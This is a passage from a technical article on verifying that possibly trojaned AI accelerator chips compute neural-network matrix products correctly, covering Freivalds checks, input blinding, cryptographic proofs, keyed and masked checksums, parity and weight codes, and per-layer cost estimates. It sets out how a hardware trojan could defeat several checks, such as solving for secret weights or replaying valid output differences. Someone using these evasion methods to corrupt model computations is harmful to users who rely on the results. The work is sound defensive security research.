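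VIGOR-DFA protects against a compromised operating system, driver or GPU program. Its security proof assumes that the module itself is sound, but an attacker at the foundry that makes the whole die could tamper with the module too. Moving the module to a separate chip would help. With a 25-gigabyte-per-second link, the modeled latency for BERT-Base rises only slightly, from 3.83 to 3.87 seconds, because the module needs just 1.66 gigabytes of data per server.

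### Generating one word at a time

A language model reads a prompt many tokens at a time, so a fresh check adds relatively little compute at that stage. But the model writes its reply one token at a time, and computing Ws for a fresh s then takes as much compute as the layer itself. The checker would also have to read every weight, so it would need to be about as fast as the chip it is checking.

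A server can spread this work across many users by batching their inputs. With 64 rows and a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, one fresh vector serves all the rows, and the check takes about 1.6 percent as many multiplications as the layer itself. A checker that serves a single user has no such batch, but it can store s and Ws and reuse them, as Slalom does. This reuse slowly leaks information about s.

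Maverick, the 2026 scheme by Merbaum and colleagues, avoids stored secrets by drawing sparse vectors against publicly encoded weights. The checker would still have to combine many rows of encoded weights for every layer, so Maverick moves this step to the untrusted server too. The server computes the combinations for all layers at once, and the checker tests them with a second sparse check, which takes less computation because its input is mostly zeros.

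They tested this with a server in a data center and two ordinary computers as checkers, a laptop with no separate graphics processor and a desktop with a consumer GPU. The server ran the whole model and sent back the result of every multiplication. The user's computer checked these results and recomputed everything between the multiplications. On Qwen3-32B, the computers produced text 81 to 270 times as fast as they could by running the model themselves. The baseline is again very slow. The model does not fit in either computer's memory, so the laptop takes nearly an hour to produce a 128-token reply on its own. The results for Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters, are easier to interpret. The laptop reached 7 to 15 verified tokens a second, and the desktop reached 24 to 33.

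A laptop like this nearly meets the conditions for independence. Its chips can come from a different company than the server's accelerator, it generates its own random numbers, and it controls what the user sees. It needs an authentic copy of the encoded weights, and Merbaum and colleagues identify the storage for them as a main bottleneck. The laptop can check a whole reply at the end, which is faster than checking token by token, but the user or another program may act on the text before the check finishes.

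### Hiding the inputs from the suspect chip

A checker can also hide the data from the suspect chip. In 2011, Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan proposed scrambling the inputs to untrusted hardware so that a trigger in them would not activate a trojan. Slalom has an option that does this for matrix products, though Tramèr and Boneh added it to protect users' privacy.

This calculation, done modulo 251, uses the input row x = (1, 2) and the weight matrix B from the running example. Before x arrives, the checker draws a random row r = (100, 37) and computes rB = (6, 143). When x arrives, the checker sends the chip x + r = (101, 39). The chip returns (101, 39)B = (25, 165), and the checker subtracts (6, 143) to get (19, 22), the correct first row of the product. Since r is uniformly random, so is x + r, whatever x was. So x + r reveals nothing about x, as long as the checker uses each r only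 once. If the checker used r twice, the chip could subtract one masked row from the other to get the difference between the two inputs.

An attacker who submits a chosen number or phrase can no longer make the matching values appear in the chip. With Slalom's prime of about 16.8 million, a trojan triggered by one particular value will still activate by chance, but it will do so as often in testing as in use, so testers have a fair chance of noticing. If the trigger is three particular values in a row and the chip processes a billion such triples a second, the trojan will take about 150,000 years on average to activate.

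A blinded computation still needs the check. If a trojan adds 10 to the first entry of the masked result, the chip returns (35, 165). The subtraction leaves that error unchanged, so the checker gets (29, 22). Blinding only stops the attacker from aiming the error at particular inputs.

Triggers that do not depend on the input values still work. For example, a counter can activate the trojan at a set time. Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed cutting the power regularly to reset the counter before it activates the trojan, but this fails if the trojan can store its count in permanent memory. Slalom also leaves the weights visible to the GPU, so a trojan could activate whenever a particular customer's model is loaded. An attacker could also use the number of tokens in a request or the time between requests as a trigger, since both remain visible.

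The mask also adds a lot of computation, because computing rB takes as much work as the multiplication it protects and every input needs a new r. Slalom computes rB in advance, which suits a service with quiet periods but not one that is always busy. Even with the masks ready, blinding reduced Slalom's speedup over running entirely in the enclave from about 20 times to 10.7 times on VGG16.

Maverick builds its masks from a few columns of a public matrix, so the checker can remove them using a table that anyone can compute once. This relies on the cryptographic assumption that such masks look random. Merbaum and colleagues show that an earlier shortcut, meant to reduce the overhead of Slalom's masks, could reveal linear combinations of the input. Blinding also requires a round trip for every multiplication, so Maverick needs a fast local link for it. In a test of this mode, a trusted Nvidia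 H200 GPU took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token to supervise an untrusted one, not counting mask preparation. A second GPU of the same model would be a poor checker against a trojan from the manufacturer.

### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the checker needs no secret. The machine that runs the model commits to every intermediate value, then computes responses to challenges derived from a hash of those commitments. Anyone can recompute the challenges and check the responses later, on any hardware. Even the suspect chip can produce the proof, because a trojan in it could make the proof invalid but would have only a negligible chance of getting a false proof accepted.

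The machine that produces the proof does the extra computation. In 2016, Wahby and colleagues put the overhead of existing systems at at least 100,000 times the original computation. Solberg has reduced it to between 41 and 50 times for language models converted to whole-number arithmetic. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model and keeps its weights hidden. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the overhead by committing to all parts of a computation and proving only a random selection.

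| System | What it proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg | 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| FlashProve, as Merbaum and colleagues report | The next token after a 1,024-token prompt, for a model with 400 billion parameters | 58.8 seconds on one GPU | About 21 seconds |
| Lim and Yong | 5 of 163 parts of one run of a model with 70 billion parameters | 1,259 seconds on a server without a GPU | 46.3 seconds |

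FlashProve is more efficient when it batches requests. Solberg cites about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24.

Sampling weakens the guarantee considerably. Lim and Yong always prove the parts that handle the prompt and the answer, plus three drawn at random from the remaining 161. If exactly one of those 161 is wrong, the sample misses it 98 percent of the time. An auditor who repeats the draw on 160 runs with the same fault has a 95 percent chance of finding it, but if a trojan corrupts only one important reply, the auditor gets only one draw. Someone other than the prover must also choose the sample, after the commitments are final. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could keep making new commitments and checking which parts they select until the sample avoids the false part. Each attempt took Lim and Yong only 12.5 milliseconds on a small model.

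Proofs still take too much computation to cover every reply from a live service. They make more sense when the person checking does not have the weights. They also make more sense when a third party may want evidence months later, because a secret check convinces only those who trust the checker that held the secret.

### Whether trust has only moved

Xue and colleagues concede that their design moves trust to other hardware rather than removing the need for it. Anyone who extracts the keys from one of their modules can defeat the protection for every session that uses those keys. The same objection applies to enclaves. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged in 2018 that researchers had already found several ways to extract secrets from SGX. Later, the Plundervolt attack used software to lower an Intel processor's voltage until the enclave made arithmetic errors. One such error during the comparison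 can be enough to defeat a checker, because the calculated odds of 1 in 22 billion for a 50-layer network assume that the comparison works. Small dedicated security chips have also had exploitable flaws, and every checker has its own supply chain that must be trusted.

Still, a simple checker is harder to attack. Wahby and colleagues suggest making it at a trusted domestic plant, or using a processor made before hardware trojans became a concern. Neither is possible for a leading AI chip. Older chips are also easier to inspect, since an optical microscope can resolve features of 350 nanometers but not the far smaller ones on a modern chip. Even then, the image may not show dopant changes like those of Becker and colleagues. An owner who trusts no single supplier can buy checkers from two unrelated ones and release a result only if both accept it.

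This reply is strongest for a checker that only compares sums. Slalom's enclave and Maverick's laptop also carry out all the steps between the multiplications. In a language model, these include attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. A 350-nanometer chip might handle the comparisons for a large model, but it would have difficulty computing attention over a long document. The designer then has to trust a faster and more complex chip for those steps, or find a way to check them too.

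## Using a keyed checksum that travels with the data

Freivalds' check requires the checker to have A. The 1984 scheme does not, because the chip carries the checksum row of A through the multiplication, so anyone who receives the product with its checksums can compare them. This helps when results pass through several devices before someone checks them. To keep this convenience and add secrecy, a designer might replace the row of ones with a row of secret weights, w. The weighted sum of the rows of A is then a keyed checksum, also called a tag because it accompanies the data.

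### Why secret weights are not enough

Take the matrices from the running example and w = (3, 5). The tag is

$$3\times(1,2)+5\times(3,4)=(18,26)$$

The chip multiplies the tag by B, just as it does the rows of A, and returns (272, 316). The checker computes the same weighted sum of the returned product's rows, 3×(19, 22) + 5×(43, 50), and also gets (272, 316).

But the chip has received both A and the tag. The unknown weights a and b satisfy a + 3b = 18 and 2a + 4b = 26, and the only solution is a = 3 and b = 5. A trojan that solves these equations can add 5 to the 19 and subtract 3 from the 43. The weighted sum of that column stays at 272, but the first picture's scores become 24 and 22, which puts it in the wrong class. Drawing a new w for every product doesn't help, because the chip receives each tag with its matrix, so the trojan can solve for the new w too.

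The trojan doesn't even need to solve for w. Suppose it changes the 7 in B to a 9 and lets the chip carry on as usual. The product now has the rows (23, 22) and (51, 50), and the tag becomes (324, 316). The checker computes 3×23 + 5×51 = 324 and accepts. The same thing happens for any change D to B, since

$$(wA)(B+D)=w\big(A(B+D)\big)$$

The tag depends on A and w but not on B, so a passing check shows only that the chip multiplied A and the tag by the same matrix, which need not be B. This second attack also works when A has more rows than columns, where a single tag is not enough to determine w.

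### Masking the tag

Both attacks depend on the chip having the exact tag. The checker can hide the tag by adding a random row r to it before sending it. With r = (7, 11), the chip receives (25, 37) instead of (18, 26), multiplies it by B, and returns (384, 446). The checker needs rB = (112, 130), computed from a trusted copy of B. The checker subtracts rB from the returned row and compares the result, (272, 316), with the weighted sum of the rows of C.

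Suppose the trojan adds 1 to the top left entry of B. The product then has rows (20, 22) and (46, 50), and the masked tag is (409, 446). After the subtraction, the checker has (297, 316), but the weighted sum of the returned product is (290, 316). The difference of 7 is the first entry of r, because the mask was multiplied by the altered B while the checker subtracted a value computed from the true B. The earlier attack, which preserved the published row sums by changing 7 to 9 and 8 to 6, would leave a mismatch of (22, −22).

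For a general bound, let all the arithmetic be modulo a prime q, and let the checker draw every entry of w and r uniformly. For each possible w, exactly one r produces the masked tag that the chip receives, so the masked tag reveals nothing about w. Whatever the trojan does to A, B or the results, the chip returns some product AB + E and some masked row (wA + r)B + F. The check passes only if

$$(wA+r)B+F-rB=w(AB+E),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad F=wE$$

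If the product is wrong, E has a nonzero column, and F = wE gives at least one equation that w has to satisfy. The trojan has to choose E and F without any information about w, so it succeeds with probability at most 1/q, by the same argument as for Freivalds' check. The bound also covers changes to A if they happen after the checker computes the tag.

The weights and the mask must both be secret. If the checker used the published weights (1, 1) and kept only the mask secret, the chip would receive (11, 17). A trojan could then add 10 to the 19 in the product and 10 to the first entry of the returned tag. The mask cancels in the subtraction and the weighted sum rises by 10 on both sides, so the check passes for every r.

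The checker must also use a new mask each time. Suppose the next input matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the checker reuses the mask (7, 11), so the masked tag is (28, 34). The trojan subtracts the previous masked tag and gets (3, −3). The two input matrices differ only by (1, −1) in the first row, so the first weight must be 3. From then on, the trojan can add 1 to an entry in the first row of a product and 3 to the tag entry below it without failing the check. With fresh masks, the checker can keep the same w, subject to the earlier bound for reused secrets.

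Each fresh mask requires a new trusted product rB, which takes as much work as sending one input row through the layer. That is little extra work for a large batch, but for a single input row the checker could compute the result itself with the same effort. A trusted machine can prepare these products in advance, as in Slalom's method for hiding inputs. Even so, Freivalds' check with a stored s and Bs needs less preparation and gives the same bound, so it is the better choice for a checker that has A. The masked tag is useful when one trusted device sends the data and another checks the result, because the second device needs w and rB but not A.

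### The same construction in cryptography

The masked tag is a matrix version of a one-time message authentication code. Two people who share secret numbers a and b can protect a message v by attaching the tag av + b. Someone who intercepts v and its tag has one equation with two unknowns. To replace v with v + 1, the interceptor would have to add a to the tag, but the intercepted pair reveals nothing about a. The weights w correspond to a and the mask r to b, so r, like b, may be used only once. Unlike an ordinary code, which protects a message that arrives unchanged, the masked tag has to remain valid after the chip multiplies the data.

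Cryptographers need the same property in secure multiparty computation, where several parties compute on data that none of them may see. The usual method splits each value v into random shares that add up to v. The parties also hold shares of a global key Δ and of the tag Δv. Suppose two parties work modulo 251, with v = 19 and Δ = 3. Their shares of v might be 100 and 170, since 270 − 251 = 19, and their shares of the tag 200 and 108, since 308 − 251 = 57. If the first party adds 10 to its share of v, v becomes 29. To keep the tag valid, it would have to add 10Δ = 30 to its share of the tag, but it doesn't know Δ. The tag needs no separate mask because each party sees only random-looking shares of it.

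*CompactTag* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) uses tags of this kind for neural networks, in a setting where all parties but one may cheat. When the parties reveal a value, each computes its share of the difference between the tag and Δ times the revealed value. They commit to these shares before opening them, and the shares must add up to zero. A wrong value passes with probability 2⁻ˢ, where s is the length of the key in bits. To reach this bound with k-bit integers that wrap around, the parties use s extra bits in every share and tag. Without these bits, adding $2^{k-1}$ to a value could go undetected half the time, as in Freivalds' check.

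Multiplying two shared matrices also requires trusted preparation, which gives the parties shares of two random matrices and their product. These serve much the same purpose as r and rB. The parties then multiply twice, once for the data and once for the tags. Wang and colleagues started from a protocol in which the tags took about 30 percent of the running time after preparation. They reduced this to 2 percent by combining the columns of the tag matrices with public random weights, so a single column is enough to check a whole product. The total running time after preparation fell by up to a third.

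The next layer's multiplication needs a tag for every entry, so a single column of tags is not enough. The parties therefore generate a full set of tags by an efficient method that a cheater could corrupt, then use the single column to verify it. Tags that must be carried through many layers therefore take more work than tags that only verify a single product.

The keyed tags in Xue and colleagues' protected module belong to this family. Their security comes from dividing the secrets among separate machines. A single chip that holds A, B and the complete tag lacks this division, so the checker has to add a mask.

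### Parity codes with hidden wiring

TPAD, the 2015 design by Wu and colleagues, applies a keyed checksum to the results a chip computes, using parity bits instead of weighted sums. Each check bit records whether a randomly chosen subset of the output bits contains an even or odd number of ones. A given set of several flipped bits changes a random check bit about half the time, so r check bits miss it with probability about $2^{-r}$. Every output bit belongs to at least one subset, so the code always detects a single flip.

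The key is the choice of subsets, which Wu and colleagues hide with switches that the owner sets after manufacture. Each switch connects a pair of wires straight through or crossed, so the foundry has the layout but doesn't know which connections the finished chip will use. Between 64 and 80 switches affect each check bit. The researchers tried to work out the settings from the lengths of the wires and were right half the time, no better than guessing. Even an attacker who guessed each switch with 95 percent accuracy would get all 64 right only 3.75 percent of the time.

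The table covers three of the circuits they tested. The detection rates are for what they call uninformed attacks, which don't require detailed knowledge of the design.

| Circuit | Check | Added area | Added power | Logic attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 3 random parity bits | 114–122% | 34% | 87.5% |
| Processor | 8 random parity bits | 157–165% | 60–61% | 99.6% |
| Data compressor | Decompress the output and compare it with the input | 27–34% | 9–10% | 99.998% |
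| Fourier transform, 128 points | Weighted sums of inputs and outputs | 7.4% | 7% | 99% |

The 7.4 percent and the 99.998 percent in the summary of results come from different circuits. The 99.998 percent was measured on manufactured test chips of the compressor, and the 0.002 percent of attacks that it missed made the compression worse without changing the text. The processor has a high overhead because its check bits have no simple relation to its inputs, so the circuit that predicts them has to repeat a large part of the processor's logic.

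The Fourier transform is closest to a matrix multiplication, since its output is a fixed matrix times its input. The owner loads a list of weights y for the inputs and its Fourier transform Y for the outputs. The two weighted sums must agree, up to a constant factor and rounding error. This is the stored-secret form of Freivalds' check, and it adds only 4 percent to the area. The parity bits that protect the chip's input and output pins add the other 3.4 percent.

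High detection rates against uninformed attacks are weak evidence of the key's value. Lasheras, Canal and colleagues used no key in *Securing RSA Hardware Accelerators through Residue Checking*. They placed a small trusted circuit beside an encryption circuit to repeat its arithmetic on remainders after division by a public number. The check caught all four trojans in a standard benchmark set and added less than 3 percent to the area. None of those trojans targeted the check. On a circuit with longer outputs, a trojan could evade it by adding a multiple of the public number to the output.

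For TPAD, the main concern among informed attacks is a trojan that learns the code while the chip runs. Wu and colleagues note that it could do this by storing outputs with their check bits and solving linear equations. With 100 output bits, this could take 100 recorded outputs, or 10,000 bits of storage. They expect inspection of the finished chip to reveal this much extra circuitry, because it should already reveal much smaller additions. The smallest trojan they found that bypasses the check on the processor needs 396 transistors.

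However, linearity allows a simpler attack. The difference between two valid outputs, including their check bits, is also a valid pattern. A trojan at the output pins can record one such difference and apply it to a later output, and the check bits will still match. The trojan doesn't need the code to do this. For 100 output bits and 8 check bits, the attack takes about 108 one-bit memory cells plus some control logic. In TPAD, each chip also combines its check bits with those from the previous cycle, but a trojan with access to both can undo this, as long as it carries its correction forward into later cycles. The secret subsets correspond to the weights w in the matrix example, but the design lacks a fresh mask that the trojan cannot remove.

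### Keyed codes for stored weights

Other keyed codes protect a neural network's weights in memory, mainly against Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. Ten well-chosen flips reduced the accuracy of one image classifier, ResNet-18, from 70 percent to 0.2 percent.

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides the weights into groups, uses a secret 16-bit key to decide which weights in a group to add and which to subtract, and keeps two bits of the total as a signature. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes the total by 128, and the two bits are chosen so that a single change of this size always changes the signature. Two flips in opposite directions would cancel in a plain sum, but with secret signs they cancel only about half the time. Otherwise they change the total by 256, which also changes the signature.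 Each group takes its weights from across the layer at a secret spacing, so an attacker has trouble putting two flips in the same group.

The checker detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 chosen bit flips in ResNet-18. In simulation, the signatures added 0.58 percent to the running time when each group contained neighboring weights, and 1.83 percent when the weights in each group were scattered. The detection rate depends on using scattered groups. When a signature fails, the system sets every weight in that group to zero. With groups of 512 weights, this brought accuracy after ten flips back to about 61 percent.

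Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method but not the key. This attacker made ten extra flips to cancel the effect of the first ten on the checksum. Detection fell sharply when each group consisted of neighboring weights, but hardly at all when the weights in a group were scattered. Still, a two-bit signature gives very little protection against someone who can rewrite a group freely, since a random signature matches one time in four.

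The more recent *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) needs no separate storage because it puts check bits in the lowest bits of the weights, where changes hardly affect the network. Its hardware checker reads the weights in blocks of 16 on their way from memory to the multipliers. It treats the top seven bits of each weight as data and reads 14 check bits from the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. The checker caught all 70,192 single flips in tests, and the code guarantees detection of up to four flips in a block. The checker adds 0.41 percent to the area of a small accelerator and doesn't slow it down.

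The code is public, but the checker combines the check bits with a secret stream of bits, so an attacker who changes the weights can't compute valid check bits from the code alone. The stream comes from a 20-cell shift register whose starting contents are stored in fuses on the chip. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that about 40 bits of output are enough to predict such a stream, and they suggest a small cipher as a stronger replacement.

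A stronger stream would not stop an attacker who changes the existing check bits instead of computing new ones, as in the case of a secret mask with published weights. The attacker chooses which data bits to flip, uses the public code to work out which check bits would change, and flips those too. The block then passes because the flips leave the secret stream unchanged. Five flips in the right places may be enough. Random flips will rarely form such a pattern, but software that can write to the weight memory can produce one at any time. Rahaman and colleagues designed the checker for a small number of flips and don't claim a cryptographic guarantee.

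Both schemes protect data only until it reaches the multipliers. If a trojan in the multipliers changes the 19 in the product to a 29, the stored weights are still correct, so neither checker raises an alarm.

### Where to keep the key

TPAD, RADAR and SANAI all keep the secret on the chip that uses it. TPAD stores its switch settings in the layers above the transistors, using resistive memory, which keeps its contents without power. RADAR stores its key and signatures in on-chip memory, and SANAI stores its starting value in fuses.

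Setting the key after manufacture limits the attacker, because the trojan's designer has to finish the circuit before the key exists. A trojan that always adds the same error therefore can't contain an error chosen to suit the key. The owner has to set the key, because a foundry that set it during final testing would know it. Permanent storage also has an advantage over memory that the owner must reload, because a trojan near the pins could copy the key each time it is loaded. The Fourier check in TPAD has this weakness, since the owner loads y and Y at every start.

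None of this hides the key from a trojan that can read it while the chip runs. The key reaches the checking circuit over wires, and a trojan can connect to them. In SANAI, it would need to read only the 20 cells of the shift register; in RADAR, it would need 16 key bits and the spacing of the groups. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can't tamper with the on-chip memory, which is reasonable for Rowhammer but not for a trojan on the same chip. Reading all of TPAD's switches would take more connections, but the trojan can instead use the recorded difference between two outputs.

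An experiment by Rahaman and colleagues suggests how much a stolen key helps an attacker. Besides the hardware checker, SANAI has a software decoder that corrects errors, and a key determines how the decoder groups the weights. The researchers attacked a language model with half a billion parameters and a perplexity of 17.65. When an attacker who knew the method but not the key introduced 1,300 errors, the decoder corrected them well enough to bring the perplexity back to 17.65. When the attacker also had the key, the same number of errors raised the perplexity to more than 312,000.

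With a masked tag, the suspect chip never holds the key. It receives A, B and the row (25, 37), while w, r and rB stay in the trusted devices that make and test the tag. Those devices must meet the same conditions as any independent checker. If they are separate, they must also use the same fresh mask for each product and keep it secret from the chip, for example by generating the masks from a shared secret seed.

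## Counting the cost for one layer

A secret check needs so few multiplications that most of its overhead comes from moving the numbers to a checker the trojan cannot reach. One layer of a language model is enough to estimate this overhead, and the calculation is easy to repeat for another machine.

### Multiplications

Suppose a chip sends 2,048 tokens through a layer at once. The input X is a 2,048-by-4,096 matrix, the weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, and the output Y is 2,048 by 4,096. Computing Y takes 2,048 × 4,096 × 4,096 multiplications, about 34.4 billion.

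A Freivalds check with a fresh vector s takes 16.8 million multiplications to compute Ws, then 8.4 million each to multiply X by Ws and Y by s. The total is 33.6 million, or 0.1 percent of the layer's multiplications. A checker that has stored s and Ws needs only 16.8 million, or 0.05 percent.

In general, checking a layer with $n_1$ inputs and $n_2$ outputs on $m$ tokens takes $m(n_1+n_2)+n_1n_2$ multiplications with a fresh vector and $m(n_1+n_2)$ with a stored one. Each further vector adds the same number again. With ten vectors, the percentages rise to about 1 percent for fresh vectors and 0.5 percent for stored ones.

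### Sending the data to a checker

In a 16-bit format each number takes 2 bytes, so X and Y take 16.8 MB each, or 33.6 MB together. NVIDIA rates its current data-center GPU, Rubin, at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The layer needs 68.7 billion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately, and would take 17 microseconds at that rate.

PCIe is the standard link between a GPU and the rest of a server. NVIDIA lists its speed on Rubin as 256 GB/s, counting both directions, so data can leave the GPU at 128 GB/s. Sending X and Y to an outside checker at that rate takes 262 microseconds, 15 times as long as computing the layer.

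To repeat this for another machine, let the chip do P operations per second and the link carry R bytes per second. For m tokens, an n-by-n weight matrix and b bytes per number,

$$\frac{\text{transfer time}}{\text{computing time}}=\frac{2mnb/R}{2mn^2/P}=\frac{bP}{nR}$$

The number of tokens cancels out, so a longer prompt doesn't improve the ratio of transfer time to computation time. A wider layer does, but the two times are equal only at n = 62,500. Lower precision makes the ratio worse. Using 8-bit floating-point numbers halves the data, but Rubin computes more than four times as fast, so the ratio rises to 33. An exact check on 8-bit integers also needs the 32-bit totals from before rounding, which brings X and Y to 42 MB.

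The gap has grown with newer hardware. A chip with 10¹⁵ operations per second takes 0.07 milliseconds to compute this layer, and the previous generation of PCIe, at about 63 GB/s, takes 0.53 milliseconds to move the data, about 8 times as long. Since then, the chip has become four times as fast and the link only twice as fast.

Both rates are peaks, and real links can be much slower. On a PCIe 5 machine, Chen and colleagues measured only about 15 GB/s between the GPU and the memory it shares with the protected part of the processor. The data then had to be copied into protected memory, at up to 32 GB/s. Transferring X and Y at 15 GB/s would take 2.2 milliseconds, while the GPU in that machine, an older and slower model, could compute the layer in about 0.5 milliseconds.

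The formula also explains why an external module barely slowed the design by Xue and colleagues, even though each number takes 32 bytes there. Their GPU has to do exact 61-bit arithmetic, which its fast matrix circuits cannot handle, so P is small and the GPU is the bottleneck.

Other paths out of a Rubin GPU are faster than PCIe:

| Path | Speed | Time for X and Y | Compared with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
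| PCIe to the server | 128 GB/s | 262 µs | 15 times |
| Data-center network | 225 GB/s | 149 µs | 9 times |
| NVLink-C2C to NVIDIA's own processor, if one GPU has it to itself | 900 GB/s | 37 µs | 2 times |
| The GPU's own memory | 19,200 GB/s | 1.7 µs | 0.1 times |

The fast links connect the GPU to hardware that is less independent of it. NVLink-C2C connects it to a processor from the same company, so someone who tampers with designs at that company could alter both.

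### Checking on the chip itself

Running the check on the suspect chip avoids the link, but the chip has to read X, W and Y from memory again. Reading these 67 MB takes 3.5 microseconds on Rubin, which is 20 percent of the layer's computing time, although the check needs only 0.1 percent of the layer's arithmetic. Storing Ws reduces the time to 10 percent. A program can reduce it further by doing the check while the numbers are still in the chip's caches.

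In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) timed the check on NVIDIA's older H100, using ten random vectors and 32-bit numbers. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, counting multiplications gives a predicted overhead of 0.7 percent. The measured overhead was 8.1 percent with the ten vectors combined into one thin matrix, and 55 percent with the vectors processed one after another. For 32,768-by-32,768 matrices, the overhead fell to 0.48 percent with 32-bit numbers but was 2.69 percent in bfloat16, because the matrix circuits speed up the full product much more than the thin ones.

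These percentages are low enough for detecting accidental faults, but a check in this position is weak against a trojan. Xue and colleagues point out that a corrupt checking program on the GPU could read the random challenge before choosing its errors, or falsely report that the result passed.

### One token at a time

When a model writes its reply, only one row goes through the layer per step. A check that computes Ws anew then saves no work over redoing the layer's multiplication, so the checker needs a stored Ws, which cuts its work to 8,192 multiplications.

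The balance between computing and sending data also changes. Rubin could do the arithmetic for one token in about 8 nanoseconds, but reading the weights from memory takes 1.7 microseconds, so the memory read determines how long the layer takes. The input and output rows for each token total 16 KB, which PCIe transfers in 0.13 microseconds. The link can therefore keep up until the chip serves 13 users at once. With 64 users, the transfer takes nearly five times as long as reading the weights.

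For small batches, the number of round trips matters more than the number of bytes. Even a tiny message takes on the order of a microsecond to cross such a link and return, and Xue and colleagues count two round trips per checked layer for an external module. If the next layer has to wait for the check, those trips can take longer than computing the layer.

In attention, the model adds a new row to its stored values with every token, so there is no fixed weight matrix to prepare for. Chen and colleagues therefore extend the secret product with each new row instead of recomputing it. With 10,000 earlier tokens and 128 numbers per row, recomputing one step of the weighted sum takes 1.28 million multiplications. Multiplying the new row by the secret vector and then checking the sum takes about 10,300.

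### Training

Training takes three matrix multiplications per layer, one to compute the output and two to compute the gradients for the inputs and the weights. Because the weights change at every step, the stored Ws must be recomputed each time, which takes 16.8 million multiplications per vector. That is 0.05 percent of the multiplications in the forward product for 2,048 tokens. The percentage falls if each step covers more tokens, which is one reason Tramèr and Boneh suggest training with very large batches.

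But the checker needs the new weights to compute the new product. They take up another 33.5 MB, as much as X and Y together.

With the simplest training rule, the checker can avoid this transfer. Let G be the matrix of error signals from the next layer, and η the step size. The rule subtracts $\eta X^{\mathsf T}G$ from W, so the checker can subtract $\eta X^{\mathsf T}(Gs)$ from its stored Ws. This takes about 16.8 million multiplications and requires only X and G, which the checker has to verify anyway. However, developers usually train language models with rules such as Adam, and the shortcut fails for these because they scale the change to each weight separately. Rounding the weights after each step would also make the stored product drift from the true one.

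### The options side by side

The published row and column checksums add 25.2 million multiplications, because the chip computes an extra row and an extra column of the product. The masked keyed checksum needs 50.3 million. The trusted devices do 33.6 million of these to make the tag, prepare the mask and test the result. The suspect chip does the other 16.8 million when it multiplies the masked tag by W.

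Full recomputation takes the most arithmetic. Le Fèvre, Herault and colleagues timed it on an ordinary processor in *A comparison of several fault-tolerance methods*, alongside ABFT and a check that compares Cw with A(Bw) after the multiplication. With few errors, ABFT and the Cw check took about the same time, and recomputation was the slowest. When the processor used many cores, even comparing the two copies of the product became slow, because all the cores were reading from memory at once.

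The table applies to 2,048 tokens on Rubin with one check vector. For the separate checkers, it assumes that the checker connects over PCIe, that it has trusted copies of the input and the weights, and that results leave the system only through it.

| Option | Multiplications | Data over the link | Secrets to hold | Delay before release | Trojan positions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published checksum on the chip | 25.2 million | None | None | About 1 µs | Array, and inputs after the sums, but only for errors that don't balance |
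| Secret check on the suspect chip | 33.6 million, or 16.8 million with a stored Ws | None | s, and Ws if stored | About 2–4 µs | Array, if the trojan can't read s or reach the comparison |
| Secret check on a separate chip | 33.6 million, or 16.8 million with a stored Ws | 33.5 MB | s and Ws if stored; none after a fresh check | About 260 µs | Inputs, array, sums, alarm, and changes to the result after the check |
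| Masked keyed checksum | 50.3 million | 33.5 MB and two short rows | w, and a fresh r and rW for each product | About 260 µs | The same, including changes on the way to the device that tests the tag |
| Full recomputation on a separate chip | 34.4 billion | 33.5 MB | None | About 260 µs on an equally fast chip | The same, if the second chip has no matching trojan |

When a fresh check runs on a separate chip, the checker must also hold and read all the weights, a requirement the table leaves out. The weights take up 64 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters, while a stored product needs only a few thousand numbers per layer.

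Recomputing the whole model instead of one layer cuts the data transfer to almost nothing, since the second machine needs only the prompt and can compare the final tokens. But the second machine then needs about as much computing power as the first, and the arithmetic on both must give the same bits.

### Ways to move less data

A checker that computes the steps between multiplications already has the next layer's input, so the chip needs to send only Y. This halves the transfer time to 131 microseconds. The laptop in the design by Merbaum and colleagues works this way, so it has to compute attention itself.

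Having the chip send only Ys, 2,048 numbers instead of 8.4 million, is unsafe because a trojan that receives s can compute the correct X(Ws), return that as Ys, and keep the wrong Y. Making the chip send a hash of Y first doesn't help, because nobody can calculate Ys from a hash. Lim and Yong point out that an auditor who has only a commitment to secret weights likewise can't multiply them by a random vector. The auditor needs the weights themselves, an authenticated way to open the commitment, or another kind of proof.

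Putting the checker near the GPU's memory removes the slow link. To keep up with Rubin on this layer, each second it would have to read about 2 TB of data and do about 10¹² multiplications for each stored secret vector. At one billion cycles per second, that takes about 1,000 multipliers per vector, a small circuit for such a chip. But a checker on the GPU die would not be independent, because the same factory would make both. A checker inside the memory stacks could come from another company, since GPU makers usually buy their memory, but it would miss any result that stays in the GPU's caches.

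Delayed checking lets the chip continue while the checker works, and it makes using a new vector for each check practical during text generation. Suppose the checker waits until the model has written 1,000 tokens, then checks all 1,000 rows of a layer's output with one new vector. This takes 25 million multiplications, compared with 16.8 billion for the layer, and the checker doesn't have to keep a secret between checks. Merbaum and colleagues call checking a reply at the end "optimistic verification". By then the user has read the reply, and software may have acted on it.

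If the chip processes long prompts without a break, PCIe can carry the inputs and outputs of only about one layer in 15, so delaying the checks just lets unchecked results accumulate. At full speed they would fill Rubin's 288 GB of memory in about 0.15 seconds, so the checker has to sample. The chip can first send a short hash of each result, and the checker can then choose which results to fetch. If it fetches 6.5 percent of them, it misses a single corrupted layer 93.5 percent of the time. A trojan would have to corrupt about 45 layers before the chance of catching it reached 95 percent.

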